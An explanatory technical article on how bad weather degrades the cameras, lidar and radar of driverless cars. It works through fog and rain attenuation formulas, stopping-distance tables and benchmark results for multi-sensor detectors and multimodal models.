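Crash rates miss most of these problems. The closed-lane incidents caused no reported collisions or injuries, and police reported no injuries in Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also includes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. That rate can fall while such problems continue. Faults shared across a fleet also make crash statistics less reliable, because the usual uncertainty ranges for crash counts assume that crashes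 are independent. A single bad update could cause a cluster of crashes in one week, so a fleet's future safety is more uncertain than its past crash count implies.

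## What do rain, fog, snow and glare do to cameras, lidar and radar?

Fog is the hardest weather for cameras and lidar, because its droplets scatter the light that both depend on. Radar passes through fog almost unweakened, but its resolution is too low to replace cameras and lidar. Rain usually reduces their range less than dense fog does, but it adds false signals, and heavy snow can cover the sensors within minutes. Rain, snow and ice also reduce grip, so a car often needs more room to stop just when its sensors detect things later.

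### Cameras: fog, glare, darkness and drops

In fog, the light from an object fades on its way to the camera, while the fog scatters daylight into the lens and adds an even grey. The usual formula for the two effects is Koschmieder's law, which Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, used to add fog to simulated driving scenes:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−ad).

I is the brightness that the camera records, J the brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog and d the distance. The attenuation coefficient, a, sets how quickly light fades with distance. The difference in brightness between two objects at the same distance shrinks by the factor t.

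Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, the wall behind has 80, and the fog has 200. If t, the fraction of light that gets through the fog, is 0.22, the camera records about 160 for the coat and 173 for the wall, so the difference between them shrinks from 60 to 13. If t is 0.05, the difference is 3, which can disappear in image noise.

Meteorologists define visibility, V, as the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. If a is the attenuation coefficient, then e^(−aV) = 0.05, so aV = ln 20 and a ≈ 3/V. Fog with 50 m visibility therefore has an attenuation coefficient of about 0.06 per metre. In that fog, the fraction of light transmitted, t, is 0.22 at 25 m and 0.05 at 50 m.

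Measuring the contrast of the whole image can miss this loss. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) used a camera, a lidar and a radar to record a car in an indoor hall with artificial rain and fog. The foggy daylight images had the highest overall contrast, even though the fog made the car much harder to detect.

Glare saturates cameras. Each pixel can register only so much light, and anything brighter looks equally white. A low sun, or its reflection from a wet road, can therefore hide a pedestrian or a traffic light in that part of the image. A shorter exposure recovers the bright area but turns the shadows black. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) describes a test at 200,000 lux, about twice the strength of direct sunlight, in which the camera could make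 out almost nothing. The paper notes that high-dynamic-range cameras, which cope with a wider span of brightness, reduce the problem. Glare was among the conditions in the nine Tesla crashes that NHTSA asked about in 2026.

In the dark, a camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs anything that moves. The night images in the hall were the blurriest. Headlights help less in fog because the droplets reflect some of the light back into the lens.

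A drop of water on the lens or windscreen acts as a small extra lens and distorts whatever is behind it. According to Zhang and colleagues, a single drop can disable a camera. Snowflakes can melt on the glass and refreeze into an opaque layer. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) adds condensation to these problems. Wipers and heaters deal with much of this, but only where the carmaker has fitted them.

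### How fog shortens a lidar's range

A lidar supplies its own light, so darkness doesn't affect it, but each pulse has to cross the fog twice. The power that returns from an object at range R is

P = C × ρ × e^(−2aR) / R².

C covers the laser's power and the optics, and ρ is the share of light that the object reflects. The R² accounts for the reflected light spreading out on its way back, and the exponential accounts for the light lost to fog over the round trip of 2R. At 200 m, fog with 50 m visibility leaves e^(−24) of the light, or about 40 parts in a trillion.

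Suppose a lidar can just detect a certain object at 200 m in clear air, where a is close to zero. In fog, it can detect the same object at the range R where the returning power is equal to that minimum:

e^(−2aR) / R² = 1 / 200², which simplifies to R × e^(aR) = 200.

With a = 0.06, the solution is about 31 m, since e^(0.06 × 31) is 6.4 and 31 × 6.4 is about 200.

The car has to be able to stop within that distance. If it travels at speed v, takes 0.5 seconds to start braking and then slows at a rate b, it needs 0.5v + v²/(2b) metres to stop. On a wet road, with b = 5 metres per second squared, it can stop within 31 m from speeds up to about 55 km/h (34 mph). On ice, with b = 1, it has to stay below about 27 km/h (17 mph).

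| Visibility | Lidar range | Highest safe speed, wet road | Highest safe speed, ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 200 m | 152 km/h | 70 km/h |
| 600 m | 113 m | 113 km/h | 52 km/h |
| 300 m | 85 m | 96 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 100 m | 48 m | 70 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 50 m | 31 m | 55 km/h | 27 km/h |

A human driver who can just make out an object 50 m away and needs 1.5 seconds to start braking would have to stay below about 58 km/h on the wet road and 31 km/h on ice to stop in time. In this example, these limits are not much higher than the car's, because its quicker reaction almost makes up for the shorter range of its lidar.

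Measurements roughly agree with the equation. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four lidars in a French fog chamber with targets that reflected 90% of the light. At visibilities below 40 m, the lidars detected the targets only at distances well under 25 m. For the two Velodyne models, which have a clear-air range of 120 m for bright objects, the equation gives a range of 22 m at 40 m visibility. The targets were damp and shiny and always faced the lidars, so the results are an upper bound on detection range.

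More laser power helps little in fog. Doubling it would extend the example lidar's range from 200 m to 283 m in clear air, but only from 31 m to 35 m in the fog. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) gives a simplified formula in which range in bad weather grows only with the logarithm of the signal's strength. Adjusting the noise filter and recording more than one echo per pulse also added only a few metres of range in the fog chamber.

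### What the simple model leaves out

The equation counts only the light that comes back from the object, but fog droplets also reflect light to the sensor, which is called backscatter. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, calculated both signals for a solid object 30 m away. In thick enough fog, the droplets near the car produced the stronger signal, so the lidar would report a point in mid-air instead of the object. In real recordings, these false points appeared mostly where the road was open, because a hillside or other nearby surface sends back a stronger echo than the fog, while open space sends back none. False points therefore tend to appear in the space the car would drive through.

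Some lidars record the last echo of each pulse as well as the strongest. This helps in fog because the echo from a solid object arrives after echoes from the fog in front of it, but Hahner and colleagues still found many false points among the last echoes.

The 200 m figure also depends on how reflective the object is. In clear air, the Velodyne models in the fog chamber could detect a bright object at 120 m, but they could detect an object that reflects 10% of the light only up to 50 m. In fog with 50 m visibility, the darker object's range falls to about 17 m according to the equation, so on a wet road the car would have to stay below about 39 km/h. Detecting an object is also easier than recognising it. In one chamber test that Zhang and colleagues describe, with 17 m visibility, a lidar detected a person at 13 m but received too few points to identify them.

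The model treats fog as uniform, as does *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020). Real fog is patchy, so a car can drive from a thin patch into a thick one before it has slowed down. Droplet size also matters, and *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) examines how it changes attenuation and backscatter. In the fog chamber, the lidars did worse with small droplets than with large ones at about 13 m visibility, but at higher visibilities they did equally well or better with small droplets.

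The formula a ≈ 3/V is approximate. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023) uses a formula for coastal fog that gives about 3.9/V for lidar. This would shorten the range in the example from 31 m to 26 m and lower the safe speed on a wet road to about 50 km/h.

The stopping distance applies to a stationary object. If another car approaches on a narrow road, the two cars' combined stopping distances must fit within the 31 m, so each would have to stay below about 37 km/h on a wet road.

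### Lidar wavelengths: 905 or 1550 nanometres?

Most automotive lidars use infrared light with a wavelength of 905 nanometres (nm), and some use 1550 nm. In dense fog, the wavelength itself makes almost no difference. By Srivastav and Mandal's formula, fog weakens 1550 nm light only 2% more than 905 nm light, which would shorten the 26 m range by about 0.3 m. Bijelic and colleagues cite laboratory measurements in which fog's effect did not depend on wavelength between 600 and 1500 nm when visibility was below 500 m.

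Safety rules permit much stronger pulses at 1550 nm because the front of the eye absorbs this light before it reaches the retina. *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) reports that 1550 nm lidars seem to perform better in heavy fog for this reason. But ten times the power would extend the example lidar's range only from 31 m to 44 m.

Liquid water absorbs 1550 nm light more than 100 times as strongly as 905 nm light, which puts 1550 nm lidar at a disadvantage in rain. A film of water 1 mm thick absorbs less than 1% of 905 nm light in one pass but about two-thirds of 1550 nm light. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) compares the two types of lidar on the road in heavy rain. The 905 nm lidar recorded scattered false points from drops and splashes, while the 1550 nm lidar returned far fewer and weaker points, with clusters of false ones close to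 the car. A 905 nm lidar therefore needs better filtering in rain, while a 1550 nm lidar loses more of the scene, which filtering cannot restore.

### Lidar in rain and snow

Rain contains more water than fog but blocks much less light, because the water is in fewer, larger drops. For drops much bigger than the wavelength, the attenuation coefficient is roughly

a ≈ 1.5 × W / (D × r),

where W is the mass of water in a cubic metre of air, D the density of water and r the radius of the drops. Fog with 0.2 grams of water per cubic metre, in droplets with a radius of 5 micrometres, gives 0.06 per metre, the value for 50 m visibility. Heavy rain with 1.2 grams, in drops with a radius of 1 mm, gives 0.0018, about 30 times less. In that rain, the 200 m lidar would still reach about 150 m.

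Published estimates of how much heavy rain, about 25 mm an hour, weakens lidar differ widely. Srivastav and Mandal calculate that lidar loses less signal than radar, which would leave a lidar with a 200 m range able to see more than 140 m. Zhang and colleagues give a loss of 35 decibels per kilometre, which would cut the same lidar's range to about 94 m, but they tie that figure to visibility below 500 m, so it may describe fog better than rain. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula a = 1.45 × (rain rate)^0.64 for signal loss. It doesn't state the unit, but if the loss is per kilometre, the range would be about 80 m. The estimate based on drop size supports the longest of these ranges.

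Rain also causes problems that aren't included in the attenuation figures. In the indoor hall, a lidar received about 14,000 points from the ground when it was dry and 8,000 in rain, partly because puddles deflected the pulses away from the sensor. In fog with 8 m visibility, it received only 2,000. The lidar also recorded raindrops close to the sensor as objects. Drops on a lidar's window reduced the signal by 25% to 50%, depending on their size, according to a study that Zhang and colleagues cite. That would shorten a 200 m range to between 141 m and 173 m.

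Snowflakes are solid, so lidar can mistake them for obstacles. Zhang and colleagues describe tests in Finland and Sweden in which the test car and a car in front of it kicked up snow, leaving large empty areas in the lidar data ahead of and behind the test car. They found similar gaps in Canadian recordings with no vehicle directly ahead, possibly because snow had collected on the lidar's window.

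Temperature also affects lidar. One common lidar has a minimum operating temperature of −10°C, and a change from −20°C to +60°C can shift a lidar's timing enough to add about a metre to every distance it measures.

### Radar

Car radar operates at 77 gigahertz, with waves about 4 mm long. Fog droplets are 1 to 40 micrometres across, at least 100 times smaller, so the waves pass them with almost no scattering. Panwar and colleagues therefore left the radar data unchanged when they added fog to their simulated scenes.

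Raindrops are closer in size to radar's wavelength than fog droplets are, so they affect radar more. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) gives a radar equation in which the returning power falls as e^(−2aR)/R⁴, where R is the distance to the object and a is the attenuation coefficient. The exponent of R is four for radar and two for lidar because a radar beam spreads out on the way to the object as well as on the way back, while a lidar's narrow beam lands almost entirely on the object.

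Zhang and colleagues put the radar signal's loss in heavy rain (25 mm an hour) at about 10 decibels per kilometre. For a car 100 m ahead, the signal travels 200 m and loses 2 decibels, or 37% of its power. The range shrinks by a much smaller proportion, because the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of distance. A radar that could just detect a car at 200 m in dry air could still detect it at about 165 m. In wet snow equivalent to 10 mm of water an hour, the loss is about 6 decibels per kilometre and the range about 177 m.

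Rain also reflects radar waves. The radar in the hall detected raindrops up to 5 m away in rain of 16 mm an hour and up to 11 m away at 98 mm an hour, a rate that Zhang and colleagues consider rare even in the tropics. Srivastav and Mandal expect these echoes to cause few false alarms about moving objects, because the drops appear almost stationary to the radar. But software that learns to ignore stationary echoes may also miss a stopped car.

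Radar's main weakness is its low resolution, even in good weather. In Srivastav and Mandal's comparison, the best car radars can separate two objects about 1° apart, older short-range radars need about 4°, and a spinning lidar needs 0.1°. At 50 m, those angles correspond to 0.9 m, 3.5 m and 9 cm. An older radar could detect an object ahead but not which lane it was in, and even the best radars could not make out a pedestrian's outline.

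Material covering a radar can also weaken its signal. Liquid water absorbs and bends radar waves, while ice lets most of them through. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) cites research in which a layer of water distorted the beam but a layer of ice had no effect, so wet snow and slush are probably worse than clean ice or dry snow. Heavy snowfall can cover a car's sensors within three minutes, according to *RADIATE* (2020), a set of radar recordings in bad weather.

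### What weather does to the road and the traffic

Even with perfect sensors, a car would have to drive differently in bad weather. Braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip, so the combined acceleration, √(braking² + cornering²), cannot exceed the maximum that the grip allows. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that snow cuts the grip of a dry road by half or more. On ice that allows only 1 metre per second squared, a car taking a bend with a radius of 100 m at 36 km/h uses all its grip to stay on the road and has none left for braking. At 27 km/h, it has about 0.83 metres per second squared left for braking.

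The car also has to estimate its grip on the road. Measuring wheel slip is accurate, but only for the surface already under the tyres. Yang and colleagues use an AI model that classifies the road as dry, wet or snowy from the front camera's image, and software adjusts the car's speed and following distance to match. In simulation, the car completed every trial. However, the model updates its classification only every two seconds. At 55 km/h, a car travels 31 m in that time, which is the whole range of the lidar in the fog example. The model also has no category for ice or standing water.

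Snow hides lane markings and can change the apparent shape of the road. Many driverless cars find their exact position by matching lidar points to a stored map, using landmarks such as kerbs, walls and poles. A snowplough can bury a kerb and leave a bank half a metre further into the road. The software could mistake the bank for the kerb and misplace the car by the same distance. A car 2 m wide in the centre of a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m to spare on each side, so that error would use up most of the margin. Satellite positioning works through clouds and rain, but tall buildings can block or reflect its signals. Ground-penetrating radar detects features beneath the road surface, which snow doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues gave it almost perfect scores in every kind of weather but also rated it the hardest sensor to install.

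Flooded roads are difficult because none of the usual sensors measures water depth directly. A camera records the surface, which may be muddy or reflect the sky. Lidar pulses mostly bounce away from smooth water, so a shallow puddle and a deep flood can both appear as a gap in the lidar data. Radar waves penetrate less than a millimetre of water. Depth matters because about 30 cm of fast-flowing water can carry away a small car.

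The car can sometimes estimate the depth of floodwater from a map. If the water's edge is where the map puts the road 40 cm above the bottom of an underpass, the water is 40 cm deep at its deepest. The car would need an accurate map of the road's height and a way to locate the water's edge from a distance. On a 2% slope, a 5 m error in locating the edge changes the estimate by 10 cm. The method also assumes that the flood has not washed away the road.

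Other road users also behave differently in bad weather. Drivers slow down by different amounts, follow wheel tracks instead of lanes, or stop on the hard shoulder, and pedestrians walk in the road where snow covers the pavement. A prediction system trained mainly on dry days may treat all of this as unlikely. The risk of an accident is about 70% higher in rain, according to research cited by Zhang and colleagues, so the car also has to allow for more mistakes by others.

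### How much each sensor loses

The ranges in the table are for a lidar and a radar that reach 200 m in clear air. Where the table gives a score instead, it comes from a literature review by Zhang and colleagues and runs from 0 (negligible) to 5 (false or failed detections). A score of 2 means occasional small errors, 3 means errors up to 30% of the time, and 4 means errors 30% to 50% of the time. These scores are judgements and are less precise than the calculated ranges.

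| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar (77 gigahertz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, 50 m visibility | 22% of contrast left at 25 m, 5% at 50 m | Range falls to about 31 m, plus false points near the car | Almost no loss |
| Rain, 25 mm an hour | Score 4 | Range falls to between 80 m and 150 m, depending on the estimate | Range falls to about 165 m |
| Snow | Score 2 while it falls, 3 once it covers the road | Score 5 | Range falls to about 177 m in wet snow, 10 mm an hour |
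| Strong light | Score 5, with almost nothing visible at 200,000 lux | Score 2 | No loss |
| Darkness | Little visible beyond lights | No loss | No loss |
| Water on the lens or cover | One drop can disable it | 25–50% of signal lost, range falls to 141–173 m | Distorted beam, some signal lost |
| Dirt on the lens or cover | Score 5 | Up to 75% of range lost in a test with dust | Score 2 |

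## How much accuracy is lost in bad weather, and how much can be recovered?

Dense fog cut the accuracy of one lidar-only detector by more than half, while a detector that combined lidar with cameras and radar lost only 4 points in the same fog. Heavy snow does more damage. On the benchmark used for most recent results, a strong detector with all three sensors scores about 22 points lower in heavy snow than in clear weather. Better software usually recovers 3 to 8 points, but almost nothing once a sensor is completely covered. These figures are less reliable than they look because scenes in bad weather are often easier in other ways, and some detectors score higher as the weather gets worse.

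### How average precision works

Researchers usually score a detector by its average precision (AP), which combines missed objects and false alarms into one number from 0 to 100%. Take a scene with four cars. The detector outputs five boxes, each with a confidence score. From most to least confident, the boxes are correct, correct, false, correct and false, and the fourth car has no box at all. Precision is the share of the boxes so far that are correct. It is 1/1 at the first car found, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and the missed car counts as zero:

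AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 69%.

Now fog hides the third car, and backscatter produces a false box that ranks between the two remaining correct boxes. Precision is 1/1 at the first car and 2/3 at the second, so AP falls to (1 + 0.67) / 4 = 42%.

A detected box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box has the right size for a car 4.5 m long but sits 1.5 m too far forward, the two boxes share 3 m of length and cover 6 m, so the IoU is 0.5. Recent tests usually use 0.5 as the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the box could be 2.4 m too far forward and still count as correct. Bird's-eye AP compares the boxes as seen from above, and 3D AP is stricter because it also compares their heights.

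### From fog recordings to K-Radar

The driving datasets of the 2010s contained hardly any bad weather. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland to collect some. They recorded 1.4 million frames and labelled every hundredth, but only about 1,000 of the labelled frames show dense fog, with visibility below 100 m. The researchers cite an estimate that thick fog occurs in 0.01% of typical driving in North America. They therefore trained their detectors on clear weather alone and tested them in all conditions.

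The table gives the AP for cars of medium difficulty, which excludes the most distant and most hidden ones.

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| All sensors, combined at the last stage | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| All sensors, combined at every stage | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
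| The same, with entropy weighting | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

In dense fog, the detector that combined its sensors at the last stage scored 10 points lower than the camera alone. Lidar and camera nearly always agree in clear weather, so the detector's training had included few cases where one was badly wrong.

Entropy weighting is an early method for reducing reliance on an unreliable sensor. The software divides each sensor's picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and calculates each patch's entropy, a measure of how varied its values are. A patch of uniform fog has low entropy, while a patch with the edges of a car has more. The network converts the entropy into a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the patch's signals by it. During training, the researchers also switched off sensors at random so the network could not depend on any one. The weighting raised accuracy by about 4 points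 in dense fog and 5 in clear weather.

Although fog does not help cameras, the camera's score rose slightly from clear weather to dense fog. Bijelic and colleagues warn that scores can rise because the scenes get simpler. Fewer cars are hidden behind others when there is less traffic or when drivers leave longer gaps on ice.

Datasets released after RADIATE added more winter weather and better radar. The Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC) has 7,000 lidar frames from Canadian winters. *K-Radar* (2022) introduced a dataset of 35,000 frames with 93,300 labelled objects, in conditions from clear skies to heavy snow. Its four-dimensional (4D) radar measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. Most of the recent research uses this dataset.

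### Camera, lidar and 4D radar together

*Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) reports the strongest K-Radar result. Its detector uses all three sensors and reaches 87.2% bird's-eye AP and 73.6% 3D AP at an IoU of 0.5. The previous best, the lidar and 4D radar detector L4DR, reached 77.5% and 53.5%.

Many earlier designs combine the signals from all sensors into one block of numbers, so losing one sensor corrupts the whole block. Paek and Kong first translate each sensor's signals into a common format and divide the area ahead into patches. Their network then sets how much weight each sensor gets in each patch. They train it on all seven combinations of the three sensors, so it learns to work when one or two are missing.

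Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to L4DR and reported results for each kind of weather. One version of the network simply combined the camera with the other sensors, while another first estimated how reliable each part of the image was. The table gives bird's-eye AP at an IoU of 0.5.

| Weather | Lidar and radar | Plus camera | Plus camera, weighted by reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
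| Normal | 76.8 | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| Overcast | 88.6 | 83.5 | 88.2 |
| Fog | 89.7 | 92.2 | 93.9 |
| Rain | 78.2 | 79.1 | 82.6 |
| Sleet | 59.3 | 59.2 | 63.0 |
| Light snow | 80.9 | 85.7 | 88.5 |
| Heavy snow | 53.8 | 58.4 | 60.4 |
| All | 77.5 | 78.6 | 82.0 |

Nobody has labelled the reliable pixels in thousands of images, so to train the weighting, Park and colleagues labelled whole images as clear, partly covered or fully covered. From the clear and fully covered images, the network learned to judge whether the camera's signal at each spot matches the lidar and radar signals. These match scores became training targets for a small network that rates every part of a new image from 0 to 1. The detector then reduces the signal from the worst parts to a fifth of its strength.

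The targets used to train the weights matter more than the weighting itself. When the network learned its own pixel weights from the final detection result alone, the overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4. A car whose software learns the weights this way may therefore do worse than one that weights all pixels equally.

Researchers disagree about how much lidar still adds in bad weather. Park and colleagues added lidar to an existing camera and radar detector, and its score rose from 66.3 to 87.1 in fog and from 40.4 to 49.1 in heavy snow. *RadarXFormer* (2026) presents a detector using only a camera and 4D radar that beats lidar-based ones in fog and heavy snow, and overall, with a 3D AP of 57.6%. But that figure uses an IoU threshold of 0.3, which is loose enough to hide most of radar's position errors. The cheaper camera and radar pair may be enough to detect that something is ahead, but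 the evidence still favors lidar for telling whether a car is in this lane or the next.

### Higher scores in heavier snow

In the K-Radar results above, every version of the detector scored about 12 or 13 points higher in fog than in clear weather. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) investigated the same kind of anomaly in snow. It tested five lidar detectors of different designs on two winter datasets, and all of them became more accurate as the snowfall grew heavier.

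The researchers' new dataset, WADS-3D, was recorded in Michigan's Upper Peninsula and has some of the heaviest snowfall of any driving dataset. It has 4,100 frames and 30,104 labelled cars. They tested detectors on it that had trained only on clear-weather recordings from a similar lidar. The other dataset, CADC, uses a lidar with half as many laser channels, so they retrained the detectors on half of its frames with the snow removed, then tested them on the other half with the snow left in.

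To measure snowfall, the researchers counted the lidar points that came from snowflakes. One filter picked out isolated points, and another kept those with weak reflections, which are typical of snow. Flakes made up 9% of the points in WADS-3D on average and 28% in the worst frame, compared with 7% and 21% in CADC. They then sorted the frames into groups by the number of snow points, with about the same number of cars in each group.

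Removing snow points before detection raised AP by an average of 6.7 points on WADS-3D, so falling snow does harm detection. On CADC, filtering made almost no difference. Yang and Bos conclude that detectors can learn to ignore moderate snow but need a filter for heavy snow with a high-resolution lidar. Training could also explain the difference, since the detectors tested on CADC had been trained on it, while those tested on WADS-3D had not been trained on that dataset. In both datasets, scores still rose with snowfall after filtering.

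The cars in heavier snow returned more laser points. The correlation between snowfall and the average number of points per car was 0.82 in WADS-3D and 0.73 in CADC, while the distance to the cars showed no significant trend in WADS-3D. In a statistical model fitted to predict which cars the detectors would find, snowfall had almost no influence. The number of points and the distance together carried 40–50% of the weight in WADS-3D, and the number of points alone carried about 55% in CADC.

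Yang and Bos offer three hypotheses for why snow might help. It could smooth over bushes and verges, so that cars stand out better from the background. It could add lidar points to the car, because a layer of snow makes the car bigger and a lidar cannot separate a flake from a body panel a few centimetres behind it. Or it could change how the car's surface reflects light. Smooth paint acts partly like a mirror and deflects a slanting laser pulse away from the sensor, while snow scatters light in all directions, so more of it returns. In a separate controlled study, they compared clean and snow-covered vehicles using four kinds of lidar. The snow-covered vehicles were effectively larger and reflected more light, which supports the explanations that involve snow on the car.

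The evidence is good but incomplete. Judging from the significance levels, the correlations rest on only about 10 groups of frames for WADS-3D and 15 for CADC. The snow count may also depend on the scene. In fog, false points appear mostly where the road is open, and if snow behaves similarly, the frames with the most snow points would also have the fewest obstacles in front of the cars. The study covers only cars. Pedestrians are smaller, they move, and they may shed the snow that makes a parked car easier to detect. The researchers plan to test whether pedestrians benefit at all.

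For cars, part of the improvement is real, because lidar detects a snow-covered car more easily. But a higher score in heavy snow doesn't show that the detector tolerates falling flakes, because a benchmark that sorts its frames by weather severity compares different cars as well as different weather. A fairer comparison would match cars by distance and number of laser points, or record the same streets in both conditions. Simulations that add snow to clear recordings keep the cars the same, and they usually show accuracy falling steadily as snow gets heavier. However, most add snow only to the air, not to the cars, so they leave out the effect that Yang and Bos found.

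### Training with simulated weather

Images of real fog are scarce, so developers add fog to clear images. Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, did this with images from Waymo's public dataset, using a neural network to estimate the distance of every pixel and then applying Koschmieder's law to add the fog. Visibility in their four fog levels ranges from roughly 100 m in the lightest to 25 m in the densest. They trained a separate camera detector for each level and tested it on all four. The table gives the recall, the share of objects the detector found.

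| Trained on | Clear | Fog, 100 m visibility | Fog, 25 m visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 0.363 | 0.276 | 0.076 |
| Fog, 100 m visibility | 0.346 | 0.337 | 0.225 |
| Fog, 25 m visibility | 0.224 | 0.256 | 0.232 |

The clear-weather detector lost almost 80% of its recall in the densest fog. Training on the lightest fog recovered about half of that loss and reduced recall in clear weather by only 5%. Training on the densest fog recovered hardly any more and reduced clear-weather recall by more than a third. The researchers suggest that very dense fog removes so much from an image that a network has little left to learn from.

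These detectors had an easy test because the same formula produced the fog in training and in testing. Results in real fog have been worse. Bijelic and colleagues trained a camera detector on clear images that software had restyled to look like bad weather. Although the software had learned from samples of the test weather, the detector scored 77.0 in real dense fog, against 78.3 for one trained only on clear images.

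### Adapting to unseen weather

A self-driving fleet will eventually meet weather that is missing from its training data. To study how detectors handle this, Li, Geng and colleagues trained lidar and radar detectors on clear weather, rain and sleet from the K-Radar dataset, then tested them in fog, snow and overcast conditions (*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, 2026).

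Their method treats the lidar signal in bad weather as a damaged version of a clear one and repairs it in three small steps, using the radar signal as a guide. During training, the repair network is penalized if an object detector trained only on clear-weather data cannot find the objects in the repaired signal. It is also penalized if another network, which distinguishes clear-weather data from the rest, does not classify the repaired signal as clear.

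Across the kinds of weather not seen in training, the method raised the average bird's-eye AP from 67.1 to 70.9. The score rose from 81.3 to 88.8 in fog but only from 31.7 to 35.9 in heavy snow. In another test, the detectors were trained on clear weather and light snow and then tested on heavy snow. The method scored 37.9 there, against 30.6 for L4DR, but lost 3 points in clear weather. It gained nothing in the densest simulated fog and scored slightly worse than L4DR in the heaviest simulated snow. Li and colleagues explain that too little structure survives in the lidar data to repair in such conditions.

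Training on real examples of heavy snow appears to improve accuracy much more than adaptation does. L4DR scored 53.8 in heavy snow for Park and colleagues, whose training data included it, and 31.7 for Li and colleagues, whose data did not. This 22-point gap is about five times what adaptation recovered. The teams' set-ups also differed, and L4DR scored 8 points higher in clear weather for Park's team. The gain from the snow data is therefore probably smaller than 22 points, but still well above 4.

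The repair also lengthens processing from 30 to 71 milliseconds per frame, and a car at 100 km/h travels 1.1 m in the added time. Skipping the repair when the data look clear reduces the average to 60 milliseconds.

### Heating and cleaning

Software can ignore a covered sensor but cannot restore what the sensor failed to record. Park and colleagues also divided the K-Radar results by the state of the camera image. With their reliability weighting, the detector scored 80.4 when the image was clear, 82.1 when snow or rain covered part of it, and 59.0 when nothing was visible. The detector without a camera also scored 59.0 when nothing was visible, so the weighting kept the useless image from lowering the score. Simpler fusion scored 55.6 in the same conditions.

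Heating, wiping or spraying a camera could recover at most roughly the 21 points lost between clear and fully covered images. The real gain must be smaller, because lidar and radar often perform worse in the same weather, and no wiper can remove fog. None of these studies tested heaters or cleaners directly. For lidar, the range lost to water drops is a better guide to the benefit, since a clean window would restore up to about 60 m of a 200 m range. Cleaning also has to work while the car is driving, because heavy snow can cover the sensors again within minutes.

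### Do multimodal models know which sensor to trust?

Some developers hope that AI models that process images and language can handle bad weather by reasoning about it. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about K-Radar scenes. Each model received the camera image and overhead images of the lidar and radar data. The questions covered what each sensor can detect, where objects are, and what the car should do. AI models drafted the questions and answers, and people with doctoral-level training checked them.

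| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best of the other existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge how visible an object is to one sensor | 44% | 54% | 46% |
| Choose the sensor with the most reliable view | 19% | 28% | 44% |
| Check whether the sensors agree | 59% | 82% | 74% |
| Identify the main risk | 53% | 68% | 60% |
| Choose a cautious action | 92% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Judge whether a path is safe | 54% | 72% | 79% |

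Most models chose the cautious action more than 90% of the time but were poor at judging what each sensor could detect and where the danger lay. Guessing among the three levels of visibility would be right about a third of the time. A model that always answered "slow down" would do well on the question about caution, so a high score on that question is weak evidence of understanding. A car that slows down without identifying a reason will often do so needlessly, and may still steer towards a hazard.

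Yan and colleagues conclude that bad weather makes the models worse at judging visibility, but their results for the two leading models only partly support this. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged visibility correctly 56% of the time in normal weather and 57% in fog, while GPT-5 did better in sleet than in normal weather. Most of the problem for these models seems to be that they read lidar and radar images badly in any weather. Gemini may also have had an advantage because it helped refine the answers.

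Training helped with some of this. The researchers trained a small open model first on normal weather, then on bad weather using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Its score for judging visibility rose from 41% to 66%, and for judging paths from 52% to 99%. It still chose the most reliable sensor only 47% of the time and identified the main risk 61% of the time. The training and test questions came from different recordings but used the same dataset and templates, so part of the gain could be familiarity with the format. On other teams' tests of night and rain images, it scored only about a point higher than the original model.

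### From benchmark to road

Results from simulated weather depend on which sensors' data the simulation degrades. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for groups of cars that share their sensor data. In simulated fog with light traffic, the average precision (AP) of a lidar and camera detector fell from 67 to 33, while a radar and camera detector stayed at 65. The simulation added fog to the camera and lidar data but left the radar data unchanged, because the researchers knew of no validated model of how weather affects radar. The physics supports this choice for fog, but the test assumed that radar was unaffected and did not measure it.

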